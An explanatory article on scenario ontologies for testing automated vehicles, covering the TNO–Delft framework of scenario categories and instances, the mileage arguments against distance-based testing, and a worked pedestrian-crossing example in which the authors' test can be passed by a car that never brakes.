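# Scenario ontologies for testing automated vehicles: qualitative categories and quantitative instances

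## What a driving scenario is and why testers describe it at two levels

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a journey. Before a manufacturer puts one on public roads, engineers have to show that it can handle the traffic it will meet. One common method, scenario-based testing, exposes the vehicle to selected stretches of traffic, called scenarios, in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Most scenarios are short, such as a car pulling out of a side street, a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing or a lorry braking ahead.

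In one example of a cut-in, a slower car on a two-lane motorway moves from the right-hand lane into the left-hand lane, just ahead of the automated vehicle. Anyone who drives understands that description, and a safety engineer can already use it to discuss how dangerous the situation is, but a simulator cannot run it until someone supplies figures. In an invented case, the automated vehicle travels at 35 metres per second (126 km/h) and the other car at 25 (90 km/h). The gap is 20 metres when the other car starts to cross the lane marking, and the lane change takes 4 seconds. If both vehicles hold their speed, the gap closes in two seconds, and to avoid contact the automated vehicle must brake at once at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. With a gap of 60 metres, it has six seconds, and a third of that braking is enough.

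The description in words fits both versions and many others. It is a *scenario category*, a qualitative description of a kind of traffic situation without parameter values. Each version, with all its parameter values specified, is a *scenario instance*.

### The basic terms

The automated vehicle in this example is the *ego vehicle*, the vehicle from whose perspective the scenario unfolds. It is often also the vehicle under test, though *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020) does not require that. In the paper's framework, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, the ego vehicle is mainly used to decide what belongs in the description. A lorry half a kilometre behind is left out because it makes no difference to the ego vehicle. The road normally counts as part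 of the static environment, but it counts as part of the dynamic environment if a change in its temperature matters to the ego vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues admit that relevance is subjective and leave the judgement to whoever composes the scenario.

A *scene* is a snapshot of the traffic at one instant, and a scenario covers several scenes over a span of time. In the cut-in, the first scene has the two cars in separate lanes and the last has one behind the other. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, adopted these definitions from earlier work at Braunschweig and distinguished more precisely between scenery, which stays still, and movable objects. In their example, an aluminium can is scenery if it lies still throughout the scenario. If it moves at any point, the scenario's writer has to enter it as a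 movable object from the start, because a simulator cannot set scenery in motion partway through.

To judge whether the vehicle passes the cut-in, testers need a *test case*, which consists of a scenario instance and one or more evaluation criteria. Steimle and colleagues give each criterion a metric, a threshold (or a rating scale) and a period during which it applies. For example, a criterion for whether adaptive cruise control brakes properly should apply only while the cruise control is on. Engineers have argued about whether such criteria belong inside the scenario. Steimle and colleagues keep them separate, which lets one team use the cut-in to check for collisions and another use the same cut-in to check for harsh braking.

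The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as types of road, a range of speeds, weather and time of day. A scenario adds what road users do under those conditions. The ODD therefore limits which scenarios are worth describing and which terms testers need to describe them. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) compares a system for motorways with one for parking garages. Testers of the motorway system need terms for road geometry, other traffic and weather, while testers of the parking system need terms for the layout of the building and may not need any for weather.

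An *ontology* explicitly defines the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, often in a logic that software can reason with. A glossary entry for "cut-in" helps a human reader, but an ontology would relate the term to others by specifying that a cut-in involves two vehicles and two adjacent lanes, and ends with one vehicle ahead of the other in the same lane. Software could then reject a cut-in on a single-lane road as impossible, or find the cut-ins in a database whose entries never use the word. De Gelder and colleagues describe their work as a first step. They define the concepts and relations but leave for a later study the logical constraints that a computer would need to reason about scenarios.

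### Why testers do not simply count kilometres

Manufacturers have traditionally based the safety case for driver assistance systems on driving enough test kilometres to see what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the best-known case against extending this approach to automated vehicles by calculating how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety.

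Their simplest calculation assumes a fleet that never fails. Let *R* be the probability that a vehicle gets through any one mile without a fatality. The chance of *n* such miles in a row is *R*ⁿ, so after *n* clean miles a tester can claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ. Solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no deadlier, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

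That is the lower bound. If the vehicles do sometimes kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the same confidence level. If the advantage were only 5%, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% improvement in them would take about 161 million miles. Google's test fleet had covered some 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

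Waymo (2026), which grew out of Google's project, reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and its safety data page lists 271.3 million through June. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet has very probably passed the 275 million mark since. This is enough driving to settle how the fleet compares with human drivers on ordinary crashes and injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

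Waymo still has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. An advantage larger than 20% would reduce the required mileage considerably, but never below the 275 million miles without a death from the first calculation.

The harder problem is that the software changes. Waymo's published results mostly pool miles driven without a human driver across all software releases, because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. This is a reasonable way to measure how the whole service has affected road safety, but an engineer can't use it to tell whether next month's release is safe, since that release has driven no public miles without a safety driver. Waymo treats that as a separate question and assesses each new configuration against acceptance criteria before it goes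 on the road. Kalra and Paddock had already noted that the better the vehicles become, the more miles it takes to verify that a change has altered their performance. The record also covers only the places where the fleet drove. Waymo's comparison is for surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall, so it is little help to a manufacturer who wants approval for motorways in Norway.

Scenarios avoid some of these problems because testers can choose what the vehicle meets and repeat it. The cut-in with the 20-metre gap may be rare on the road, but a simulator can run it, with variations, against every release. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, consider distance-based testing infeasible from SAE Level 3 upwards, the level at which a vehicle drives itself under certain conditions but may ask a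 human to take over. In the alternative they describe, engineers first collect classes of scenario and the safety requirements that apply to each. The engineers then derive test cases from these, run them, evaluate the results and use the results in a safety argument.

Neurohr and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has weaknesses. If the vehicle passes the cut-in at gaps of 20 and 30 metres, the tester can infer that it would also pass at 25 metres only by assuming that a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the outcome. This is plausible for the mechanics of braking, but much less so for perception software built with machine learning, which can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input. The collection of scenario classes may also be incomplete, either because nobody thought of a situation or because traffic has changed since. Instead of proving that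 the vehicle has driven far enough, testers must therefore prove that they chose the right scenarios and sampled them finely enough. How well they can do this depends a good deal on how they describe scenarios.

### Words for experts, values for simulators

People and machines must both be able to use the same scenario, but at different stages of development. Menzel and colleagues went through the development phases in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and identified the form a scenario must take in each. The table summarizes their requirements and shows the cut-in example in each form, again with invented figures.

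| Phase | What engineers do with scenarios | Required form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Define the system and rate its hazards | Natural language, with an organised vocabulary | A slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle |
| System development | Turn safety goals into measurable requirements | Parameter ranges in a formal notation | Gap of 10–80 m, speed difference of 0–15 m/s |
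| Testing | Run tests and repeat them | One value per parameter, free of inconsistencies, machine-readable | Gap of 20 m, speed difference of 10 m/s |

In the concept phase, experts rate each hazardous situation by how often it arises, how badly it could injure someone and how well the people involved could still control it. They do this by discussion, so they need the situations described in words. Experts from different fields describe the same situation in different degrees of detail, so Menzel and colleagues also want a shared, partly formalised vocabulary.

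System development starts from requirements such as "keep a safe distance", which engineers cannot verify until they specify the distance in metres. At this stage a range is more useful than a single value, because engineers want to know the function's limits and the conditions in which it has to work.

For two laboratories to run the same test, every parameter in the scenario needs a single value. ISO 26262 requires a test case specification to include, among other things, the input data and their time sequence, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations. The parameter values must also agree with each other. If a simulated radar places another car at 20 metres and the simulated camera places it at 30, the resulting failure may have nothing to do with how well the vehicle drives.

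Menzel and colleagues call these requirements contradictory. Machines process ordinary language badly, and people cannot read the compact formats that machines handle best. Ranges of values also conflict with repeatable tests, which need exact values. This second conflict is milder, since a tester or a program can always pick a value from within a range, whereas turning words into numbers takes judgement. For example, a cut-in could begin when the indicator starts to flash, when the car first drifts sideways, or when a wheel touches the lane marking. Each choice gives a different gap and duration for the same manoeuvre, and the word "cut-in" does not specify which is right. De Gelder and colleagues make the general point that a qualitative description never determines a unique quantitative one. They respond with two linked kinds of description, while Menzel and colleagues use three levels.

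### One word, two meanings

The literature uses "scenario" for all of these. De Gelder and colleagues define a scenario as quantitative and call the qualitative description a scenario category. Menzel and colleagues call the description in words a "functional" scenario and the version with every value filled in a "concrete" scenario. Steimle and colleagues found three meanings of "scenario" in a single software testing standard, IEEE 829, one of them a group of test cases, and none matches the usage in vehicle testing. They advise against using "test scenario" at all, because some writers mean a scenario with pass criteria and others mean one without. Neurohr and colleagues noted a disagreement over the test phase, where a forerunner of the standard ISO 21448 used scenarios with parameter ranges and Menzel and colleagues proposed single values.

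From here on, *scenario category* means the qualitative description and *scenario instance* means the fully quantified one, regardless of the terms used in a source. A "scenario" in the TNO–Delft framework and a "concrete scenario" in the German literature are therefore both scenario instances. "Scenario" alone appears only where the difference does not matter.

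## The TNO–Delft framework: categories and instances as linked objects

De Gelder and colleagues designed the framework with a database in mind that should ultimately hold every relevant situation an automated vehicle has to cope with on real roads. By 2022, TNO's StreetWise programme was using the framework to store scenarios recorded in traffic. Engineers must be able to find scenarios in such a database, and simulators must be able to replay them. The framework therefore links its quantitative and qualitative descriptions part by part. In the cut-in example, the particular lane change refers to a general entry for lane changes, and the particular car to a general entry for cars.

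File formats for driving simulation, such as OpenSCENARIO and CommonRoad, could already describe scenarios quantitatively. De Gelder and colleagues objected that these formats had no concepts for qualitative descriptions and mostly did not define their terms.

### Four definitions

Research papers had a similar gap. For instance, Ulbrich and colleagues described a scenario as a development over a series of scenes, linked by actions and events, but did not explain what counts as an action or an event. De Gelder and colleagues wanted definitions that give necessary and sufficient conditions for using each term and are precise enough to turn into code.

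The TNO–Delft framework defines a *scenario instance* as a quantitative description of one or more ego vehicles, their static and dynamic environment, what the road users do or intend, and the events that matter to the ego vehicles. It covers the time from the first relevant event to the last.

A scenario covers an interval of time because a car changing lanes and a car straddling the marking can look the same in a snapshot. It has at least two events, one to mark the start of the interval and one to mark the end. *Ontology for Scenarios for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the framework, accepted a single event. The interval must contain all the relevant events, so a recording of the cut-in that stops before the ego vehicle brakes would not qualify. There must be an ego vehicle because events can only be relevant with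 respect to a particular vehicle.

The description must also cover the road users' activities, their goals, or a mixture of the two, because otherwise nobody could work out how they respond to events. For a recording, activities are enough. In a test, the tester wants to find out how the ego vehicle behaves, so can give it a goal instead of activities, such as reaching a point further down the road.

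An *event* is a moment, with no duration, at which a system either switches mode or reaches a threshold. The idea of a mode comes from hybrid systems theory, the study of systems that mostly change smoothly but sometimes change abruptly. Engineers commonly model such a system with an equation of the form

*ż*(*t*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *t*),

where *z* is the state (a car's speed, for example), *ż* is its rate of change, *u* is an input such as pressure on a pedal, and θ stands for the parameters. The system stays in one mode as long as the function and its parameters remain the same and the input varies smoothly. A driver who stamps on the brake ends one mode and begins another.

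Threshold events are most useful in tests. A tester who wants the other car to cut in when the gap has shrunk to 20 metres cannot know in advance when that will happen, because it depends on how the automated vehicle drives. With a threshold event, the tester specifies the gap, and the simulator starts the cut-in when the gap shrinks to that distance.

An *activity* is a quantitative description of how one or more state variables of an actor develop between two events. Examples are the ego vehicle's speed from when it starts braking until it stops braking, and the other car's sideways position during the lane change. In the doctoral thesis *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, which contains a slightly extended version of the framework, De Gelder (2022) adds that a scenario typically describes what happens and not how it comes about. If a car swerves,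 the scenario contains the path it took but can leave out the driver's fright and the mechanics of the tyres.

A *scenario category* is a qualitative description of the ego vehicle, the static and dynamic environment, and the activities or goals. It covers the same elements as an instance except for events and the time interval, and leaving these out affects how it can describe the order in which things happen.

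### The classes, pair by pair

In object-oriented programming, a *class* is a template that specifies what a kind of item stores, and an *object* is one item made from that template. A subclass stores everything its parent class does and can add more. De Gelder and colleagues turned their definitions into a set of classes and published a Python implementation, with tutorials and more functions than the article presents.

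Every object in the framework has a name and a unique identifier, and can have tags, which are keywords for searching. Qualitative objects also have a description in plain words. The classes come in pairs, one qualitative and one quantitative.

| Qualitative class | What it stores | Quantitative class | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical element category | A description of the thing in words | Physical element | Its category; properties such as size, weight, colour or radar cross-section |
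| Actor category | The type of object, such as vehicle or pedestrian | Actor | Its category; properties; a starting state; optionally a desired state |
| Activity category | The state variables and the form of the equation | Activity | Its category; the parameter values; a start event and an end event |
| Scenario category | Physical element, actor and activity categories; acts | Scenario (here: scenario instance) | Physical elements, actors, activities and events; acts |

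In the cut-in, the motorway is a physical element. Its category might describe a straight carriageway with two lanes, and the element itself might add a lane width of 3.5 metres. Steady weather and lighting are also physical elements.

The two cars are actors, which are physical elements that change during the scenario, so *Actor category* is a subclass of *Physical element category*. Whether something is an actor also depends on the scenario. Like the road with a changing temperature, a roadside unit that transmits messages to passing vehicles can be an actor, and the transmission is its activity. De Gelder and colleagues concede that it is not always obvious whether something belongs to the static or the dynamic environment, but consider it more important that it is included in one of them.

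An actor's desired state expresses its intent. For a vehicle under test, this could be a position and speed at the end of the run. The evaluation criteria in the test case, not the desired state, determine whether the vehicle drove acceptably on the way.

The scenario instance connects actors and activities, which do not refer to each other, through a list of *acts*. Each act pairs an actor with an activity. The scenario category does the same with actor categories and activity categories. One actor can appear in several acts, as when the ego vehicle holds its speed and then brakes. Several actors can also share an activity, as when two cars slow down together. An activity includes its starting value, so two cars can share it only if that value fits both. Two cars can easily share a speed profile, but sharing a profile of position along the road would require them to drive exactly side by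 side.

Each physical element, actor and activity refers to exactly one category, so thousands of recorded lane changes can refer to the same category. The reference can be a file name, a memory address or a database identifier.

The scenario instance, by contrast, has no field for its scenario category, because one instance can belong to several. The framework instead uses a method, a function attached to the class, to determine whether an instance belongs to a category.

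Events are a different kind of exception because they have no qualitative counterpart. For example, the category "cut-in" might have two acts, one in which the other car changes lanes and one in which the ego vehicle brakes. If the ego vehicle brakes first to make room and the other car then moves over, most drivers would call that letting someone in rather than a cut-in. The acts are the same, however, and without events the category has no formal way to specify which came first. Its author can state the order in the description, but only human readers will read it there.

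The class structure is also looser than the definitions about which actors a scenario needs. By definition, a scenario must have at least one ego vehicle, which is an actor, but the class diagram allows a scenario with no actors. Only a tag on an actor's category marks that actor as the ego vehicle. A program that followed only the diagram would therefore accept a scenario without an ego vehicle.

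### The equation inside the category

Although an activity category counts as qualitative, it specifies which state variable changes and what form of equation describes the change. It leaves out only the parameter values.

De Gelder and colleagues supply three forms of equation, which they call models. In the *sinusoidal* model, the state variable *z* changes at the rate

*ż*(*t*) = (π*A* / 2*T*) · sin(π(*t* − *t*₀) / *T*), for *t* from *t*₀ to *t*₀ + *T*, with *z*(*t*₀) = *z*₀.

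Here *t*₀ is the starting time, *T* the duration and *z*₀ the starting value. The authors call *A* the amplitude, and integrating the equation shows what it amounts to:

*z*(*t*) = *z*₀ + (*A* / 2) · (1 − cos(π(*t* − *t*₀) / *T*)).

At the end of the activity the cosine is −1 and *z* equals *z*₀ + *A*, so *A* is the total change in *z*. The rate of change starts at zero, peaks halfway through at π*A*/(2*T*) and returns to zero, roughly as it does when a driver presses the brake and gradually releases it.

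The *linear* model has a constant rate of change *s*:

*ż*(*t*) = *s*, with *z*(*t*₀) = *z*₀.

In the *constant* model nothing changes, and the only parameter is the value itself:

*z*(*t*) = *z*₀.

In the milder version of the cut-in, with a gap of 60 metres, the ego vehicle could slow from 35 to 25 metres per second over five seconds. An activity category for this braking might specify "speed" and "sinusoidal". The activity adds *A* = −10, *T* = 5, *z*₀ = 35 and a starting time. The ego vehicle covers 150 metres while it brakes and the other car covers 125, so the gap shrinks to 35 metres.

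The same model can describe the lane change, with the other car's sideways position as the state variable, *A* equal to 3.5 metres (one lane width) and *T* equal to 4 seconds. The lane change still needs a separate activity category because its state variable is different.

The choice of equation affects which cases a database search finds. If the category had specified the linear model, with *s* = −2, the ego vehicle would have reached the same final speed over the same distance, but its braking would have been a steady 2 metres per second squared. Under the sinusoidal model, braking peaks at about 3.1. A database search for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared would therefore find this case only under the sinusoidal model, even though the recording and the label "braking" are the same for both.

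The category therefore gives the structure of a description and the instance gives its values. Part of that structure is mathematical, so the split is not quite one between words and numbers. All the activities under one category have the same parameters with the same meaning, so an engineer can compare the activities, study how the parameter values are distributed and draw new values for further tests. If categories were described only in words, someone would first have to decide what to measure.

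The drawback is that the model for an activity is chosen before anyone looks at the data. A real driver may brake, ease off and brake again. A single sinusoid smooths over the pause. The alternative is to split the manoeuvre into several activities with extra events between them. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour may need more complex models, which they leave out of scope but consider easy to add. They also note that one braking category is enough only if all the braking activities use the same model and similar tags. Otherwise the database needs several categories, though still far fewer than it has activities.

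Later chapters of the thesis treat this commitment as a source of error. De Gelder criticises methods of generating test scenarios that oversimplify, for instance by assuming that a vehicle's speed is constant, and proposes letting the data determine the parameters. The method is singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of recordings. Each recorded scenario is then described as a weighted mixture of these patterns, with the weights as its parameters. The number of parameters must stay small, because estimates of their distribution become inaccurate when there are too many. The patterns could in principle serve as a fourth model in the framework, but an activity category that used them would depend on the data set they came from, so it would be harder to share between organisations than one that specifies a sinusoid.

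### "Braking" is an object, not a class

In the framework's software, "Braking" is an object of the class *Activity category*, not a class itself. A recorded case of braking is an object of another class, *Activity*, and has a field that points to the "Braking" object.

Something outside this structure has to fill in the field, because a program cannot use the card alone to recognise braking in a new speed trace. The card for braking contains a state variable (speed), an equation (sinusoidal), a description for human readers and a tag. If a vehicle speeds up from 25 to 35 metres per second, its trace fits the same state variable and equation, with *A* = +10 instead of −10. Only the sign of *A* distinguishes accelerating from braking, and the category leaves out the value of *A*. Somebody could therefore attach the accelerating car to the card for braking, and every object would still have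 the right fields.

An ontology in the stricter sense could define braking as any activity during which speed falls. Reasoning software could then sort activities by that rule and flag any that are misfiled. De Gelder and colleagues leave this kind of automated classification to future work.

In another chapter of the thesis, de Gelder describes algorithms that automatically tag driving data for events such as braking and lane changes, then search for combinations of tags that correspond to a scenario category. A cut-in detector of this sort can fill the database without manual labelling, but the detection algorithm then determines what counts as braking. Two organisations could use identical classes and cards but end up with different collections under the same name because they run different detectors. Anyone comparing their databases needs to see the detectors as well.

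### Comprising and including

The framework has two formal relations for scenario categories. A category *C* *comprises* an instance *S*, written *C* ∋ *S*, if *C* is an abstraction of *S*. A category *C*₂ *includes* a category *C*₁, written *C*₂ ⊇ *C*₁, if *C*₂ comprises every instance that *C*₁ comprises:

*C*₂ ⊇ *C*₁ if *C*₂ ∋ *S* for all *S* such that *C*₁ ∋ *S*.

"Comprises" connects a category to an instance, and "includes" connects a category to another category. A small database with three instances and three categories illustrates both relations.

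| Scenario instance | Cut-in | Cut-in by a lorry | Driving in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in on a dry road | Comprised | – | – |
| A lorry cuts in during rain | Comprised | Comprised | Comprised |
| A car ahead brakes during rain | – | – | Comprised |

"Cut-in" includes "cut-in by a lorry", since every cut-in by a lorry is a cut-in. "Cut-in" and "driving in rain" overlap, because both comprise a scenario in which a lorry cuts in during rain, but neither includes the other. Several earlier classifications, including crash typologies, put each case in exactly one group. De Gelder and colleagues drop that requirement, which suits a database whose users have different interests. A team working on rain-affected sensors and a team working on motorway merging can both retrieve the lorry scenario without having to agree on one way to classify traffic.

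Because of overlap, however, the three categories comprise two, one and two instances, five in total, although the database contains only three. Anyone who adds up category frequencies to estimate how often a vehicle meets dangerous situations will count some situations more than once, unless they correct for the overlap or choose categories that do not overlap.

The only lorry that cuts in in the table does so in the rain, so every recorded instance of "cut-in by a lorry" is also an instance of "driving in rain". If the formula ranged over these three instances only, "driving in rain" would include "cut-in by a lorry", which is wrong because lorries also cut in on dry roads. The relation therefore makes sense only over all the instances that could occur, recorded or not. A single counterexample in a database can refute a claim of inclusion, but establishing one requires reasoning from what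 the categories mean rather than from recorded instances.

Such reasoning needs a rule that a computer can apply to decide when a category comprises an instance, and "is an abstraction of" is not yet such a rule. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using tags to help. For example, if a category has the tag "rain" and an instance does not, the category does not comprise that instance. This works well as long as everyone tags consistently, but much of the definition then has to come from the vocabulary of tags rather than from the classes.

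### How much depends on "relevant"

The definition of a scenario instance applies the word "relevant" to both characteristics and events. Relevance determines which objects, such as lorries, to leave out, and also when the scenario starts and ends, since the first and last relevant events mark its limits. Whoever composes the scenario judges what is relevant, and de Gelder and colleagues add in a footnote that this depends on the scenario's purpose.

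Suppose a motorcyclist is riding in the right-hand lane, level with the ego vehicle, when the other car cuts in from that lane. The human driver who recorded the scene braked and stayed in lane, and the motorcyclist played no part, so someone composing a scenario from the recording could reasonably leave the motorcycle out. A manufacturer later runs the scenario against an automated vehicle that sometimes swerves to avoid a collision. The right-hand lane is empty in the simulator, so the vehicle swerves into it and passes the test, even though the same swerve would have hit the motorcyclist on the road.

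Relevance depends on what a vehicle might do, but a shared database has to serve vehicles that do not exist yet. A cautious composer can include everything within a certain distance, though this makes descriptions longer and simulations slower. That would be a sensible policy, but the definition does not include it, so the people running the database would have to adopt it and write it down.

It also weakens the framework's claim, made in the abstract of the journal article, that a definition with necessary and sufficient conditions assures that scenarios are "both complete and intercomparable". Two people can apply the definition correctly to the same recording and produce instances with different actors and lengths. The instances would be comparable in format, with actors, activities and events in the same fields, but comparing their content depends on conventions that the two people would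 have to agree on separately.

The definition is still useful. Every description of traffic leaves something out, and a definition that tied relevance to a fixed list of objects or distances would fail for vehicles with better sensors or higher speeds. De Gelder and colleagues openly state where the definition relies on judgement. The criticism applies to anyone who treats a scenario as objective because it is stored in a well-defined format.

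### An ontology still to come

In the 2020 version, de Gelder and colleagues called the framework an ontology and believed they were the first to propose one for scenarios in the assessment of automated vehicles. By 2022 they called it an object-oriented framework, which is more accurate because the classes specify which fields an object has and which objects it can refer to. An ontology with logical constraints would add rules about the contents of those fields, such as that a scenario has an ego vehicle, that braking lowers speed, or that in a cut-in the lane change comes before the ego vehicle's response.

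In the thesis version of the framework, de Gelder still lists an ontology as future work. He also suggests extending the framework to store distributions or uncertainties for the parameters of activities and the properties of physical elements. At present an activity has one value for each parameter. Recorded values come from sensors with measurement errors, so a gap stored as 20 metres might have been 19 or 21, and the database has no standard place to record that uncertainty. The research recommendations at the end of the thesis cover input data, operational design domains, the explainability of driving systems, software updates and simulation, but not the ontology.

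*Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which presents an ontology-based way of modelling scenarios, lists the TNO–Delft framework among "block-based categorical structures".

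## A pedestrian crossing described as category, recorded instance and test

De Gelder and colleagues illustrate their framework with a car that stops at a zebra crossing to let a pedestrian cross. They describe the encounter as a scenario category, as a scenario instance from real traffic, and as a test for an automated vehicle. The example is small enough to check by hand, and doing so reveals a problem with the test.

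The car drives in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. A footway crosses the road at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where pedestrians have priority. The car brakes to a stop, waits until the pedestrian has passed in front of it, and drives on.

### The category

The qualitative description takes eight objects.

| Object | Class | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ego qualitative | Actor category | A vehicle, tagged as ego vehicle and passenger car |
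| Pedestrian qualitative | Actor category | A pedestrian |
| Braking | Activity category | The car's speed, with the sinusoidal model |
| Stationary | Activity category | The car's speed, with the constant model |
| Accelerating | Activity category | The car's speed, with the linear model |
| Walking straight | Activity category | The pedestrian's position across the road, with the linear model |
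| Pedestrian crossing qualitative | Physical element category | A straight two-lane road with a zebra crossing and no traffic lights |
| Crossing pedestrian | Scenario category | References to the seven objects above, and four acts |

Three of the four acts assign an activity to the car: braking, standing still or accelerating. The fourth assigns the pedestrian the activity of walking straight. The number of lanes is the only quantity in the eight objects.

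The scenario category's description in words is broader than its acts. The description is roughly "a pedestrian crosses on a zebra crossing in front of the ego vehicle". That covers a driver who slows down to let the pedestrian pass but doesn't stop, whereas the acts include a car standing still. Someone who files recordings by the description will therefore collect more of them than someone who uses the acts.

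### The recorded instance

The quantitative description uses twelve objects: the scenario instance, two actors, four activities, four events and the crossing. Positions are in metres from the centre of the crossing, with *x* along the road in the car's direction and *y* across it. Each lane is 3 metres wide, so the road extends from *y* = −3 to *y* = 3. The car is 1.8 metres wide and keeps to the middle of its lane, at *y* = −1.5, so its path is the strip from *y* = −2.4 to *y* = −0.6.

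The car starts at *x* = −20 with a speed of 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The braking activity has *A* = −8, *T* = 4, *z*₀ = 8 and *t*₀ = 0. With these values, the sinusoidal model gives the speed,

*v*(*t*) = 8 − 4(1 − cos(π*t*/4)) = 4 + 4 cos(π*t*/4),

and integrating the speed gives the position,

*x*(*t*) = −20 + 4*t* + (16/π) sin(π*t*/4).

After 4 seconds the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so the speed is zero and the car is at *x* = −4. It has covered 16 metres and stopped 4 metres from the centre of the crossing. Braking peaks halfway through at about 3.1 metres per second squared, which is firm but much gentler than an emergency stop.

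The car waits for 3 seconds and then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, to 7.5 metres per second. The pedestrian starts at *y* = −6, which is 3 metres from the edge of the road, and walks at 1 metre per second throughout. Together, these motions give the following sequence.

| Time | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m before the crossing, at 8 m/s | On the footway, 3 m from the road |
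| 3 s | 4.4 m before the crossing, at 1.2 m/s | Steps onto the road |
| 4 s | Stops 4 m before the crossing | In front of the car |
| 7 s | Starts to accelerate | In the far lane |
| 9 s | 1 m before the centre of the crossing, at 3 m/s | Leaves the road |
| 12 s | 14.75 m past the crossing, at 7.5 m/s | At the far end of the footway |

The values are consistent with each other, but they do not specify which point on the car *x* refers to, so two simulators with different conventions would replay the same instance differently. The footway is 3 metres wide, so its near edge is at *x* = −1.5. The car stops 2.5 metres short of the footway if *x* marks its front bumper, but only 25 centimetres short if *x* marks the centre of the car, which is 4.5 metres long.

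### From recording to test

To turn the recording into a test, de Gelder and colleagues remove the car's three activities, along with their acts, and give the car a goal instead. The car starts 60 metres before the crossing at 8 metres per second and should finish 20 metres beyond it at the same speed, in the middle of its lane. The longer approach gives the car more time to detect the pedestrian.

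The pedestrian no longer sets off at a fixed time. A threshold event starts the walk when the car is 2.5 seconds from the centre of the crossing at its current speed:

|*x* / *v*| ≤ 2.5 s.

The run ends when the car reaches *x* = 20, hits the pedestrian, strays too far from its path or takes more than 100 seconds.

This test consists of fourteen objects, seven of them reused. The paper's main text mentions only three of the reused objects, but the diagram's caption lists all seven, and the references in the new objects lead to the same seven.

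| | Reused | New |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Ego qualitative, Pedestrian qualitative, Walking straight, Pedestrian crossing qualitative | Crossing pedestrian (scenario category) |
| Quantitative | Pedestrian, Pedestrian crossing, Start scenario | Ego must brake for pedestrian (scenario instance), Ego, Pedestrian walking, Start walking, End walking, End scenario |

Four of the five qualitative objects already existed, compared with three of the nine quantitative ones. This fits the idea that categories are the more reusable part of the framework, although a single example proves little. The count is also a crude measure of the work saved, because a start event at 0 seconds and a realistic road layout each count as one object, though the first takes a moment to write and the second can take days. De Gelder and colleagues note that a practical description of the road would contain far more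 detail than theirs, so reusing it would save more work.

Reuse can also leave gaps. The reused pedestrian has a starting position along the road but none across it. This does not matter in the recorded instance, because the walking activity begins at time zero and sets *y* = −6. In the test, that activity begins only when the car is close enough. Until then, none of the fourteen objects specifies the pedestrian's position across the road, so the simulator or its operator has to assume one.

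The test description also has some smaller inconsistencies. The scenario instance refers to an event called "Stop walking", but the event is named "End walking". A person will guess what is meant, but a program that looks objects up by name will not find the event. In the diagram, the run ends if the car's position rises above *y* = −1, half a metre left of the middle of its lane, while the text puts the limit at *y* = 1, well into the oncoming lane. A vehicle that swerves around the pedestrian could therefore end the run under the diagram's limit but not under the text's. The diagram's limit is more plausible, because it allows the same half metre on both sides.

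### A car that never brakes

The scenario instance for the test is called "Ego must brake for pedestrian", but a car that cannot detect pedestrians and holds 8 metres per second would miss the pedestrian without braking. After 5 seconds the car is 20 metres from the crossing and the pedestrian sets off. The car reaches the crossing 2.5 seconds later, when the pedestrian has walked 2.5 metres and is at *y* = −3.5, still on the footway. The pedestrian enters the car's path at *y* = −2.4, another 1.1 seconds later. By then the whole car has passed, even if *x* marks its front bumper.

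The vehicle continues to *x* = 20 and arrives in the middle of its lane at exactly the desired speed. It therefore meets its goal, even though it never detected the pedestrian.

A cautious vehicle could do worse in this test. Suppose it detects somebody standing near the crossing and brakes gently, at a constant 1 metre per second squared, to stop 4 metres short. The ratio of distance to speed never falls below about 2.8 seconds during braking and is infinite once the vehicle has stopped, so the pedestrian never starts walking. If the vehicle keeps waiting, the run ends after 100 seconds with the goal unmet.

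The name of the test can be defended on legal grounds, but only if the tester adds a criterion for giving way. The pedestrian has priority, so a driver may have a duty to give way even when there is no risk of a collision. The listed end conditions cover only the destination, a collision, the limits on the path and the time limit. De Gelder and colleagues also relate the example to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which is meant to prevent collisions. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a test in which the pedestrian sets off at a time that would lead to a collision if the car kept its speed and direction. The values in their example do not meet this condition.

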